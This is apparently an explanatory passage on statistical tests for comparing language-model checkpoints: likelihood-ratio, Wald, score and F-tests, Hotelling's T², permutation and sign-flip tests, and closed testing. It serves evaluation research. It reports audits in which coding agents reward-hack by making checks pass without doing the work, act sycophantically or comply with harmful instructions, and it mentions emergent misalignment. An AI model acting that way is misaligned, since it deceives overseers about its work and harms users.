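Many studies compare nested models without using the likelihood-ratio statistic. For continuous scores, such as a judge's average rating, the usual tool is a linear model and an F-test. Let RSS be the residual sum of squares, the total squared distance between the scores and a model's predictions. With $n$ scores, $q$ parameters in the full model and $m$ extra parameters,

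$$F = \frac{(\text{RSS}_{\text{reduced}} - \text{RSS}_{\text{full}})/m}{\text{RSS}_{\text{full}}/(n - q)}$$

The numerator of $F$ is the improvement per extra parameter, and the denominator estimates the noise. De Lima shows that the likelihood-ratio statistic for the same models is $n \log\left(1 + \frac{m}{n-q}F\right)$, so the two statistics increase together. In large samples, the likelihood-ratio statistic is close to $mF$. The advantage of the F-test is that it is exact in small samples if the noise is normal and has constant variance.

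Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, used an F-test to study judges that choose between two answers in different languages. These judges tend to prefer text with low perplexity, meaning text they can predict well. The reduced model predicts the judge's preference from the difference in perplexity alone, and the full model adds a term for each pair of languages. Language explained further variation, most of all for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. The paper warns that errors in measuring perplexity could inflate the F-statistic. In fine-tuning studies too, if the reduced model describes some influence badly, the extra parameters may improve the fit by compensating for that, even when the effect under test is absent.

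A Wald test uses only the full model. It divides an estimated parameter by its standard error and squares the result, which for the common shift in the example gives (0.374/0.141)² = 7.03. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) includes fine-tuning as a parameter in a regression that predicts how varied the meanings of a model's responses are. The coefficient for fine-tuned models is −2.910 with a standard error of 1.398, so $z$ = −2.08 and $p$ = 0.037. Another coefficient lets fine-tuning change the relationship between diversity of meaning and entropy rate, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. A joint test of whether fine-tuning has any role in that regression would set both coefficients to zero, with 2 degrees of freedom.

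A score test uses only the reduced model and measures how far the data depart from its predictions. In the example, 278 responses are unwanted. If nothing had changed, about 139 of them should come from the later checkpoint, but 158 do. The variance of this count under the no-change model is 51.1, so the statistic is 19²/51.1 = 7.07.

The three results, 7.08, 7.03 and 7.07, all give a p-value of about 0.008. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022) describes the likelihood-ratio, Wald and score statistics as asymptotically equivalent, meaning they give nearly the same result in large samples. They can differ greatly in small samples.

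### A published example with three behaviours

The preprint *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) applied nested models to three unwanted behaviours of coding agents. It used Petri, a tool in which one language model (the auditor) invents a scenario to draw out a behaviour from another (the target). A panel of three judges then scores the behaviour from 1 to 10. Depending on the audit, the auditor received a software codebase for inspiration, transcripts of the target's answers on a related benchmark, or no extra resources. The study planned 20 audits for each combination of behaviour, resource condition and auditor-target pair.

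Judge scores are ordered, but the step from 2 to 3 need not mean the same as the step from 8 to 9. The study therefore used an ordinal logistic model. For each possible score $j$,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score} > j)}{P(\text{score} \le j)} = \eta - \theta_j$$

The cutpoints $\theta_j$ describe how common each score is, and $\eta$ is a shift that depends on the conditions of the audit. Raising $\eta$ multiplies the odds of exceeding each cutpoint by the same factor. With only two possible scores, this is the ordinary logistic model.

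In the reduced model, $\eta$ depends only on the auditor-target pair. The full model adds one parameter for the codebase and one for the transcripts, so the test has 2 degrees of freedom. A still larger model lets the effect of each resource differ between pairs. Slater and colleagues fitted these models separately for each behaviour:

| Behaviour | Any effect of resource (2 degrees of freedom) | p-value | Does the effect differ between pairs? | p-value |
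|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 5.80 | 0.055 | 6.54 on 2 | 0.038 |
| Reward hacking | 168.28 | < 0.0001 | 37.33 on 6 | < 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 4.72 | 0.095 | 21.79 on 6 | 0.001 |

Harmful compliance here means carrying out harmful instructions contained in an ordinary task. Reward hacking means making a project's checks pass without doing the work, and sycophancy means endorsing a defective code change under pressure from the user.

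The paper tests each behaviour separately. The two statistics that missed significance can be added, like the three in the invented example. Their sum is 10.51 on 4 degrees of freedom, which gives $p$ = 0.033, so the combined test would reject the joint null hypothesis that the resources affect neither behaviour.

That p-value only illustrates the arithmetic. The two behaviours were chosen after their results were known, which breaks the rule about choosing the set beforehand. The sum also follows a chi-square distribution only if the results for the two behaviours are independent. They may not be, because the audits for each behaviour were separate but shared some of the same models and the same judges. The study varied what the auditor received and never changed the target's weights, so it is not evidence about training. A fine-tuning study could use the same nested models with the checkpoint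 in place of the resource.

The sycophancy results also include a real case of opposite shifts. With GPT-5.6 as the auditor, giving it the codebase multiplied the odds of a higher sycophancy score by 0.28 when the target was DeepSeek V4 Flash and by 3.58 when it was Grok 4.5. The estimated average factor across all four pairs was 0.85 (p = 0.58), close to no effect, even though the test for differences between pairs was highly significant.

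### Where the chi-square approximation fails

Particle physicists also rely on Wilks's theorem, including in the discovery of the Higgs boson. Algeri, Aalbers and colleagues (2019), in *Searching for new physics with profile likelihoods*, list five conditions that cover most practical cases. For behavioural measures they amount to the following:

- There are enough data, including enough of the rarer outcome.
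- The true parameter values lie well inside their permitted range. A behaviour that never occurs violates this, because its log-odds are minus infinity.
- Different parameter values describe different predictions. A model in which a shift begins at an unknown training step violates this, because the step has no meaning if there is no shift.
- The reduced model is a special case of the full model.
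- One of the two models is correct. Treating correlated responses as independent violates this.

Rare behaviours are the most common problem in safety evaluations. Suppose a model gives 0 dangerous answers to 200 prompts before training and 5 to another 200 afterwards. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 6.99, which gives $p$ = 0.008 under the chi-square approximation, while the score test gives $p$ = 0.024. The Wald test fails because the estimated shift is infinite.

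Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by treating the total of five dangerous answers as fixed. If training had no effect, each of the five would be about equally likely to come from either checkpoint. The probability that all five come from the same checkpoint is then about 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, or exactly 0.061 to three decimal places. At the 0.05 level, the change would be significant under the likelihood-ratio test but not under Fisher's test.

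If an evaluator decides in advance that the common shift cannot be negative, the test statistic is zero in about half of all studies in which nothing changed. Algeri and colleagues explain that the correct distribution is then an equal mixture of zero and a chi-square with one degree of freedom. This halves the p-value when the estimated shift is positive, here from 0.008 to 0.004.

The amount of data needed for the chi-square approximation to be accurate depends on the number of parameters. *Bounds for the asymptotic distribution of the likelihood ratio* (2018) derives limits on the approximation's error based on the sample size and the number of parameters, with logistic regression as one of its examples. *On the Phase Transition of Wilk's Phenomenon* (2020) reviews research on how the approximation becomes inaccurate as the number of parameters grows, and mentions a rescaled chi-square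 distribution for logistic regression.

An evaluator can run into this problem by giving every prompt its own baseline. In the McNemar example, 24 prompts got worse and 10 got better. A likelihood-ratio test based only on those 34 prompts gives a statistic of 5.9 ($p$ = 0.015), close to McNemar's result. An ordinary logistic model with a baseline for each of the 200 prompts gives exactly twice that statistic, 11.9, and a misleading p-value of 0.0006. Adding prompts does not fix this, because each one adds another parameter.

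### Simulating from the reduced model

When the chi-square distribution is unreliable, an evaluator can estimate the right distribution by simulation, a method known as the parametric bootstrap:

1. Fit the reduced model to the real data.
2. Use the fitted model to generate an artificial dataset of the same size.
3. Fit both models to the artificial data and compute the likelihood-ratio statistic.
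4. Repeat thousands of times.
5. Take as the p-value the share of artificial statistics at least as large as the real one.

For 0 and 5 dangerous answers, the reduced model has a single rate of 5/400, or 1.25%. Simulating from it gives a p-value of about 0.018. This is lower than Fisher's 0.061 because the total number of dangerous answers varies between simulated datasets, and many contain too few to produce so large a statistic. Fisher's test is conservative because it keeps that total fixed. The chi-square p-value of 0.008 is too small by either calculation.

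Simulation also has limits. If a behaviour never occurs at either checkpoint, the fitted rate is zero, and no simulated dataset will contain any cases. More generally, Algeri and colleagues warn that simulations can give inconsistent results when the true value of a parameter that is not under test, such as a baseline rate, lies at the edge of its range. Any mistake in the reduced model also carries over to the simulated data. If real responses are correlated and simulated ones are not, the p-value will usually be too small.

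### Shuffling without removing too much

Permutation tests make fewer assumptions about the distribution of the scores. The Westfall-Young procedure swaps the labels "before" and "after", which is valid when the null hypothesis is that nothing changed, but not for every pair of nested models. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether one measure shifted more than the others and uses the largest shift as the test statistic. Swapping the labels removes the common shift along with any differences between measures. If all the measures shifted by the same large amount, the largest shift would look extreme compared with the shuffled data, even though no measure shifted more than the others.

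Statisticians call the effects that belong in both models nuisance effects. *Permutation tests for experimental data* calls simple reordering of the outcomes "generally indefensible" when such effects are present, because they account for part of the variation in the outcomes. The Freedman-Lane procedure keeps them in place:

1. Fit the reduced model and record each score's predicted value and its residual, the difference between the score and the prediction.
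2. Shuffle the residuals, or flip their signs at random.
3. Add them back to the predicted values to make an artificial dataset.
4. Fit the full model to the artificial data and recompute the test statistic.
5. Repeat, and compare the real statistic with the artificial ones.

For the question about unequal shifts, the reduced model includes the common shift, so every artificial dataset has it too.

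The procedure is approximate. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* explains that an exact test would be possible if the nuisance effects were known, but estimating them makes the residuals depend on one another. *Three-dimensional cardiovascular imaging-genetics*, which uses the procedure on heart scans, describes it as the best available for controlling both power and false positives, but *Permutation tests for experimental data* finds no generally accepted method for multiple regression. The procedure suits continuous scores better than yes-or-no ones, because a predicted rate plus a shuffled residual is rarely 0 or 1. For refusals and other two-outcome measures, simulating from the reduced logistic model is more natural.

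*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of shuffle can matter. The preprint concerns intersectional bias, in which a language model treats a combination of identities differently from what the separate identities would predict. Audits often flag a group if its ratings lie farther from a reference point than those of either identity alone, but two separate effects can add up to produce this. If a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression, it will place Muslim women 5 points from the reference (the diagonal of a 3-by-4 rectangle) without any special treatment of the combination.

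The study built synthetic datasets from real model answers, keeping the effect of each identity but removing all interactions between them, so every flag was a false positive. When the test shuffled identities across people, the usual criterion flagged an average of 66.1 of 738 groups per dataset. Shuffling removed the separate effects as well as the interactions, so the test detected any effect of identity, not just interactions. The paper's new method flagged 0.09 groups per dataset, but it changes both the statistic and the null hypothesis. A fairer comparison keeps the usual criterion and replaces only the shuffle with a Freedman-Lane procedure that flips the signs of residuals. This reduced the average from 66.1 to 0.03.

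The usual criterion was still poor at detecting real interactions after the shuffle was corrected. When Rahul and colleagues added interactions of known size, the criterion detected 32% of them with the corrected shuffle, while their own statistic, which measures the distance from the sum of the separate effects, detected 84%.

Their results also give evaluators reason to be careful with whole-number judge scores. When the study rounded its synthetic answers to a few categories, the new method produced at least one false flag in 20% of datasets, four times its target of 5%. Near the end of a scale, two effects that add up on the underlying quantity can no longer add up in the rounded scores. Similarly, a fine-tune that shifts every behaviour equally could appear to affect measures unequally merely because some scores were already close to 1 or 10.

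## How does a joint test use the correlations between measures?

In the nested-model example, every measure had its own prompts, so the joint statistic was the sum of the separate ones. Evaluators often save effort by scoring each response on several measures, such as harmfulness, honesty and tone. Those scores share much of their chance variation, and a plain sum counts the shared part more than once. In 1931 Harold Hotelling published a test that corrects for this by estimating how the measures vary together.

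### Hotelling's T²

Suppose both checkpoints answer the same $n$ prompts and the evaluator scores every response on $K$ measures. Each prompt $i$ then has $K$ paired differences, which make up a vector $\mathbf{d}_i$. Averaging these vectors gives $\bar{\mathbf{d}}$, which lists the average change in each measure. The covariance matrix is a table with $K$ rows and $K$ columns:

$$S = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mathbf{d}_i-\bar{\mathbf{d}})(\mathbf{d}_i-\bar{\mathbf{d}})^\top$$

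Its diagonal holds the variance of each measure's differences. The other entries hold covariances, which are positive when two measures tend to rise or fall on the same prompts. Dividing a covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. Hotelling's statistic is

$$T^2 = n\,\bar{\mathbf{d}}^\top S^{-1}\,\bar{\mathbf{d}}$$

The inverse matrix $S^{-1}$ does for several measures what dividing by the variance does for one. With a single measure, $T^2$ is just $z^2$.

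An evaluator could combine the measures into one score, using any positive or negative weights, and compute $z$ for the average change in that score. $T^2$ is the square of the largest $z$ that any choice of weights can produce. Choosing the best weights after seeing the data inflates the result, so the threshold for significance rises with $K$.

To get a p-value, the evaluator converts the statistic to

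$$F = \frac{n-K}{K(n-1)}\,T^2$$

and compares it with an F distribution with $K$ and $n-K$ degrees of freedom. The conversion is exact if the differences are normally distributed. *Lurking Variable Detection via Dimensional Analysis* (2017), which applies the test to an engineering problem, describes it as robust to departures from normality. In large samples, $T^2$ itself approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $K$ degrees of freedom.

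The large-sample version is a Wald test with several parameters:

$$W = \bar{\mathbf{d}}^\top \hat{V}^{-1}\,\bar{\mathbf{d}}$$

Here $\hat{V}$ is the estimated covariance matrix of the average changes. If all the measures use the same $n$ prompts, $\hat{V}$ equals $S/n$ and $W$ equals $T^2$. The Wald form is more flexible because $\hat{V}$ can come from a regression or from measures with different numbers of prompts. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) uses it to test whether the software around a model affects how often its answers are safe. The study first tests whether the coefficients for three software configurations are all zero, using one test with 3 degrees of freedom, and then makes Holm-corrected comparisons. It compares every configuration with the same baseline, so chance variation in the baseline affects all three coefficients, and $\hat{V}$ accounts for this.

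### Which measures are correlated?

When two measures score the same response, the differences in their scores between the original and fine-tuned models are usually correlated. If fine-tuning or random sampling turns a refusal into a detailed answer, the harmfulness score rises, and the length and helpfulness scores may rise too.

Measures with separate, unrelated prompt sets are independent for a given pair of checkpoints. Every covariance in $\hat{V}$ is then zero, and the Wald statistic reduces to the sum of squared z-values:

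$$W = z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_K^2$$

An evaluation may combine the two designs, for example with three measures on one prompt set and two on another. The evaluator can then compute $T^2$ within each prompt set and add the two values for a large-sample test with 5 degrees of freedom.

The test depends on correlations between the changes in the measures, which can differ from correlations between the measures themselves. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that refusals were highly correlated across categories of harm and concludes that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism. This makes correlated changes plausible but does not establish them. Two measures may both be high on the same provocative prompts before and after fine-tuning, and taking the difference removes that shared part. An evaluator should therefore estimate the covariance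 matrix from the paired differences.

### Two measures that usually move together

In an invented example, an evaluator scores responses to 100 harmful prompts in two ways. A classifier rates from 0 to 1 how far the response looks like compliance, and a judge rates from 0 to 1 how much harmful help it gives. The paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 on both measures and a correlation of 0.8. After training, both averages are 0.09 higher. Each has a standard error of 0.05, so each $z$ is 1.8 and each separate p-value is 0.072. The matrices are

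$$S = \begin{pmatrix}0.25 & 0.20\\ 0.20 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix}11.1 & -8.9\\ -8.9 & 11.1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the statistic is

$$T^2 = 100 \times 0.09^2 \times (11.1 - 8.9 - 8.9 + 11.1) \approx 3.6$$

If the judge's average had fallen by 0.09 instead, the two negative terms would become positive and $T^2$ would be 32.4. The p-values below use the chi-square distribution with 2 degrees of freedom:

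| z-values | $T^2$ | p-value | Sum of squares, ignoring correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.165 | 6.48 | 0.039 |
| 1.8 and −1.8 | 32.4 | about 1 in 10 million | 6.48 | 0.039 |

For 100 prompts, the F conversion is more accurate. It gives p-values of 0.174 in the first row and about 1 in a million in the second, so neither conclusion changes.

Chance usually moves these two measures together, so the second rise adds little evidence to the first. A plain sum counts the rises as independent evidence, which wrongly makes the result significant. When the measures move apart, the evidence comes from the change in the gap between them. Here the gap changes by 18 percentage points, and the standard error of that change is only 3.2 points because the shared variation cancels out. The change is therefore about 5.7 standard errors, which when squared gives the 32.4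 in the table.

Such a result shows that something changed, though possibly not the behaviour of interest. Suppose the fine-tuned model refuses in new, friendlier wording. The classifier, which was trained on older refusals, may mislabel the new ones as compliance, while the judge correctly finds that the model gives harmful help less often. The two measures then diverge because the classifier no longer recognises refusals reliably. The quickest way to check for this is to read a sample of the responses on which the measures disagree.

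Small opposite movements in two measures are more likely to produce a significant result as the correlation between the measures approaches 1. At a correlation of 0.95, opposite movements of only 0.6 standard errors each give $p$ = 0.0007, although neither measure has changed noticeably. An evaluator with two near-duplicate measures can avoid this by deciding beforehand to keep one or average the two.

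### Spread and concentrated changes

Even when measures are independent, joint and separate tests are sensitive to different patterns. For example, four measures with separate prompt sets might have z-values of 1.6, 1.7, −1.5 and 1.8. Their squares add up to 10.94, which gives a joint p-value of 0.027 with 4 degrees of freedom. The separate p-values lie between 0.07 and 0.13, so none is significant even without correction for multiple testing.

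With z-values of 2.7, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4, the joint test gives weaker evidence of a change than separate tests with a Bonferroni correction. The squared z-values sum to 7.58, and the joint p-value is 0.11 because the last three measures add degrees of freedom but almost nothing to the sum. The largest z-value has a p-value of 0.007, or 0.028 after the Bonferroni correction, which is still significant.

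A power calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each measure has 299 prompts of its own and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard error is 2.9 percentage points. The table gives the power of a joint test, of Bonferroni-corrected separate tests to find at least one measure that changed, and of a single test on the average of the four scores:

| True change | Joint test | Bonferroni | Averaged score |
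|---|---|---|---|
| All four rise by 5 points | 80% | 63% | 93% |
| Two rise and two fall by 5 points | 80% | 63% | 5% |
| One rises by 10 points | 80% | 83% | 41% |

The joint test has the same power in every row because, for independent measures with equal standard errors, its power depends only on the sum of the squared changes, and four 5-point changes give the same sum as one 10-point change. When the change is concentrated in one measure, the joint test falls further behind Bonferroni as the number of measures grows. If a 10-point change affects one measure out of 20, the joint test has about 48% power and Bonferroni 67%.

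Rahul and colleagues found similar results in their synthetic data when they compared their distance statistic, which covers all the answers at once, with separate Bonferroni-corrected regressions for each score or questionnaire item. For a realistic pattern across nine trait scores, the distance detected 84% of the interactions and the regressions 76%. When a single questionnaire item carried the whole interaction, the distance detected 53% and the regressions 97%, although only about half of what the regressions flagged was real. Unlike Hotelling's test, the distance adds up squared departures without adjusting for correlation, so these results are only a rough guide to how that test would perform.

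### What an averaged score loses

A test of the averaged score, like the common-shift test, works best when all the measures move equally in the same direction, and it can miss opposite changes because they cancel out. It also dilutes a change in a single measure. If one of four measures moves by 10 points and the others stay the same, the average moves by only 2.5 points.

In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on Dutch literary works and measured how closely its output followed the originals. Four of their scores measure features that could excuse copying, such as parody or quotation. Fine-tuning raised the quotation score from near zero to between about a third and a half of the maximum, but on one set of English passages the average of the four scores rose only from 0.21 to 0.25.

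Opposite changes can be larger still. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), a single-author preprint, studies a game in which a model can pay to reveal a danger that threatens its partner. After an automatic method rewrote one model's prompt, the team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate at which that model paid for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The model now guessed the danger from other clues. Averaging the two rates would show a rise of only 13.5 points and hide both changes. The intervention changed only the prompt, not the weights, but fine-tuning could produce the same pattern.

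For strongly correlated measures, however, a planned average can be better. *Hotelling's test for highly correlated data* (2010), a paper on gene expression, shows that when the correlation between measures exceeds 0.5, Hotelling's test has more power to detect a shift in one measure than an equal shift in all of them. Power tends to be greatest when about half of them shift. Highly correlated measures ordinarily move together by chance, so a shift they all share is harder to distinguish from noise than one that breaks the usual pattern.

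If every pair of the four measures in the power table had a correlation of 0.8 and all four rose by 5 points, the joint test's power would fall from 80% to about 28%, while a test of the averaged score would have 47% power. An evaluator who expects a fine-tune to move five versions of a refusal score together should therefore average them into one measure and then test it jointly with other kinds of measures.

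### Flipping the signs of paired differences

An evaluator can also find the p-value for $T^2$ without assuming a chi-square or F distribution, by tossing coins as in the Westfall-Young procedure but computing $T^2$ instead of the largest statistic. Each toss decides whether to swap the labels on a prompt, which replaces its vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ with $-\mathbf{d}_i$. The two are equally likely if training changed nothing. The p-value is the share of sign patterns that give a $T^2$ at least as large as the original.

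Tossing a separate coin for each measure would destroy the correlations between measures and make the p-values wrong in the same way as those from a plain sum of squares.

The sign-flip test suits the scores that language models produce. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) points out that the test only needs the differences to be symmetric around zero, so it remains valid when they are bounded and include many ties. The study checks every sign pattern for up to 20 tasks and draws 100,000 random patterns for 36 tasks.

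When the patterns are random draws, the original arrangement has to count as one of them. With $B$ draws, of which $b$ reach the observed statistic, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies this correction in a study of emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples. It uses 10,000 draws, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001. Without the correction, the p-value could be exactly zero, which no finite number of draws can justify.

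Small datasets limit how low the p-value can go. Reversing every sign in a pattern gives the same two-sided result, so with $m$ units to flip, the p-value cannot be lower than $2/2^m$. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) gives this limit and proves that the test never exceeds its stated false-positive rate if the symmetry holds. Its comparison has eight units, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008. With five units, the limit is 0.0625, so the test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level.

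If several prompts are variants of one another, the evaluator should flip them together as a group. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that set up software, flips 14 families of related tasks, each as a unit, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 patterns. For one pair of models, 24 of the patterns gave a difference at least as large as the observed one, so $p$ = 0.0015.

The choice of block can decide the result. Malenfant tested six metrics together by flipping whole vectors, apparently to compare two ways of prompting the models. The p-value was below 0.0001 with one choice of block and exactly 0.25 with another. The lowest p-value possible with three blocks is 0.25, so a test with so few blocks could not have detected an effect, however large.

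Symmetry is a slightly stronger condition than the joint null hypothesis. Suppose both measures rise on 10% of prompts, only the first falls on another 10%, and only the second falls on a further 10%. The model's behaviour has changed and both average changes are zero, but reversing the signs would give a different pattern. In large samples this asymmetry matters little for $T^2$, because its true and sign-flip distributions approach the same chi-square distribution when the averages are unchanged.

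### Combining p-values

When an evaluator has only a p-value for each measure, for example from a published table, several methods can combine them into a test of the joint null hypothesis. Hemerik (2026) calls these "global tests" and covers the Bonferroni, Fisher and Simes versions, among others, in *Multiple Testing*, a graduate-level introduction.

Fisher's method adds the logarithms of the p-values. If the tests are independent and nothing changed, $-2\sum \log p_k$ follows a chi-square distribution with $2K$ degrees of freedom. Simes's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the $k$th by $K/k$, and takes the smallest result. It rejects the joint null hypothesis exactly when the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure rejects at least one hypothesis.

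The Cauchy combination turns each p-value into $\tan(\pi(0.5 - p_k))$, which is very large when $p_k$ is near zero. It averages these numbers into a value $t$ and converts $t$ back to a p-value with $0.5 - \arctan(t)/\pi$. The largest numbers dominate the average, so correlation between the tests has little effect on very small combined p-values. The simplest method uses only the largest statistic, or equivalently the smallest p-value. Multiplying that p-value by the number of tests, $K$, gives the Bonferroni-corrected p-value for the joint test.

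Applied to the two sets of four independent z-values from above, the methods give these joint p-values:

| Method | Spread change | Concentrated change | Dependence it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared z-values | 0.027 | 0.11 | None (use $T^2$ for correlated measures) |
| Fisher | 0.017 | 0.17 | None |
| Simes | 0.13 | 0.028 | Some forms of positive dependence |
| Cauchy | 0.096 | 0.030 | Most forms, approximately, for small p-values |
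| Smallest p-value (Bonferroni) | 0.29 | 0.028 | Any |

Fisher's method behaves like the sum of squares and suits changes spread across many measures, while the other methods respond mainly to the measure with the strongest result. As with nested models, the analyst has to choose the method before seeing the data.

Fisher's method is also the easiest to misuse. If an evaluator accidentally includes the same measure twice, with $p$ = 0.072 each time, Fisher's method gives a joint p-value of 0.032, while Simes and Cauchy give 0.072 and Bonferroni gives 0.14.

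All of these methods ignore whether the measures changed in the same direction. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, both rows have the same two-sided p-values, so each method gives the same result whether the measures rose together or moved in opposite directions. An evaluator who has the scores for each prompt can do better with $T^2$. Sign-flipping also makes Fisher's statistic valid for correlated measures, because recomputing it for every sign pattern shows how large it gets by chance given the actual correlations.

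### Too many measures for the number of prompts

Hotelling's test has to estimate $K$ variances and $K(K-1)/2$ covariances. With 20 measures, that makes 210 numbers. When $n$ is only slightly larger than $K$, some weighted combination of the measures will hardly vary in the sample by pure chance, and dividing by its tiny variance inflates $T^2$. The F conversion corrects for this by raising the threshold. For 20 measures at the 0.05 level, it is:

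| Prompts | Smallest significant $T^2$ |
|---|---|
| 25 | 438 |
| 40 | 83 |
| 100 | 42 |
| Very many | 31.4 |

An evaluator with 100 prompts who used the chi-square threshold of 31.4 would get false positives about 22% of the time. With 25 prompts, the F threshold keeps the test valid, but the test could detect only an enormous change. If the prompts come in groups of related variants, the relevant sample size is closer to the number of groups than to the number of prompts.

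The test cannot be computed once $K$ reaches $n$. Some combinations of measures then do not vary in the sample, so $S$ has no inverse.

The same failure can occur with plenty of data if the measures are redundant. Suppose an evaluator reports the shares of responses labelled "refuse", "partial" and "comply". The shares always add up to 1, so the changes in any two determine the change in the third. This problem arises in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026), which applies a paired Hotelling test to the probabilities that a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) assigns to different actions. The solution is to drop one of the $K$ categories and use $K-1$ degrees of freedom. $T^2$ is the same whichever category is dropped.

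For a long list of measures, the most dependable remedy is to group them in advance and test the group averages. One can also leave out $S^{-1}$, use the sum or the largest of the squared z-values as the statistic, and get its p-value by flipping signs. This test is valid even with more measures than prompts. It can't detect when two near-duplicate measures have moved apart, but that may be an advantage if such gaps mostly reflect scoring.

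### Use in studies of language models

Researchers have used joint tests in work on language models, mostly to compare text from different sources. *Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?* (2025) applies several multivariate tests, including Hotelling's, to four text datasets. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) uses multivariate analysis of variance (MANOVA), which extends Hotelling's test to more than two groups. It found differences in a set of vocabulary measures across 120 texts from four ChatGPT models.

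In that study, the data failed the checks for normality and equal covariance matrices, and the paper relies on the test's robustness when groups are equal in size. *Multivariate Mean Comparison under Differential Privacy* (2021) describes equal covariance matrices as a standard condition of Hotelling's test for two independent samples. A paired comparison of checkpoints doesn't need this condition, because it analyses a single set of differences.

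*The Personality Illusion* (2025) comes closer to a joint test of training. It gave personality questionnaires to models from before and after alignment training and fitted one logistic regression that predicts the training phase from six trait scores. Testing whether all six coefficients are zero would be a joint test with 6 degrees of freedom, but the paper reports a separate Wald test for each trait. Each Wald test checks whether a trait helps distinguish the two phases once the other five are known, rather than whether the trait changed. A trait that changed could therefore have a coefficient near zero if a closely correlated trait changed with it.

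Scharrenberg and Sun gave the same generated answers 13 scores each, which suits Hotelling's test, but they tested each score separately for each language and set of passages. Testing separately made no practical difference for most of their measures. On the English passages mentioned earlier, for example, the average for writing style and narrative voice rose from 0.18 to 1.00, a change that any test would detect. A joint test would add more in studies where fine-tuning makes small changes to many behaviours.

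Joint tests of a single model before and after fine-tuning appear uncommon in published work, but the literature is large and its terminology varies, so examples may well exist under other names.

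## How should a significant or a non-significant joint result be read?

A significant joint test shows only that at least one measure in the set changed. A non-significant result supports even less, because the test may have missed a real change. In both cases, the evaluator needs further calculations before drawing practical conclusions.

### Which measure changed?

In the previous section's example of a spread change, four independent z-values gave a joint p-value of 0.027. Suppose these z-values come from the invented measures below. Each measure is the rate of an unwanted response, and each change has a standard error of 2 percentage points.

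| Measure | Change in points | z |
|---|---|---|
| A. Complying with harmful requests | +3.2 | 1.6 |
| B. Agreeing with false statements | +3.4 | 1.7 |
| C. Giving unqualified medical advice | −3.0 | −1.5 |
| D. Insulting the user | +3.6 | 1.8 |

Closed testing is a general method for finding which measures are responsible for a significant joint result. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) credits it to Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel in 1976 and explains how to carry it out in steps. The evaluator tests the joint null hypothesis for every possible set of measures, each at the 0.05 level. A measure counts as changed only if the tests reject the null hypothesis for every set that contains it. With four measures, the sets containing measure A are A alone, three pairs, three triples and the full set.

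With independent measures, the statistic for each set is the sum of its squared z-values:

| Set size | Threshold | Sets rejected | Sets not rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.49 | ABCD (10.94) | none |
| 3 | 7.81 | ABD (8.69), BCD (8.38), ACD (8.05) | ABC (7.70) |
| 2 | 5.99 | BD (6.13) | AD (5.80), CD (5.49), AB (5.45), BC (5.14), AC (4.81) |
| 1 | 3.84 | none | D (3.24), B (2.89), A (2.56), C (2.25) |

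The tests reject the hypothesis of no change for all four measures together but not for any single measure, so the evaluator can claim that at least one measure changed but not which one. The table also shows that the tests reject this hypothesis for the pair BD and every set that contains it, so at least one of B and D changed.

Closed testing also gives an upper limit on how many measures in a group are unchanged. The limit is the size of the group's largest subset that closed testing does not reject. *On the error control of invariant causal prediction* (2024) sets out this rule, which Goeman and Solari proved in 2011. For the full group in the example, that subset is ABC, so at most three of the four measures are unchanged and at least one changed. These limits hold for all groups at once with 95% confidence, so the evaluator may choose a group after seeing the results.

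Each test uses the full 0.05 level, yet the family-wise error rate stays at or below 5%. Hemerik explains that the procedure can wrongly declare a measure changed only if it first rejects the joint null hypothesis for the set of all measures that truly did not change. That hypothesis is true, so this happens at most 5% of the time.

Twenty measures form more than a million sets, but the evaluator rarely has to test them all. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* points out that the evaluator can start from the full set and test a smaller set only after rejecting every set that contains it. In the example, this takes 8 tests instead of 15. When the statistic is a sum of independent squares, the evaluator can also check just one set for each measure and set size. That set combines the measure with the smallest other squares, so it has the lowest sum.

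The result depends on which joint test the evaluator uses for each set. With Bonferroni's test, closed testing declares the same measures changed as Holm's procedure, and whenever it rejects the full set, it also identifies at least one changed measure. Hemerik calls such procedures consonant. The sum of squares lacks this property, which is why it can detect a change spread across several measures without attributing it to any of them. It also needs stronger evidence to single out one measure. With four measures, a z-value above 3.08 is always enough, compared with 2.50 under Bonferroni.

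### Direction and size

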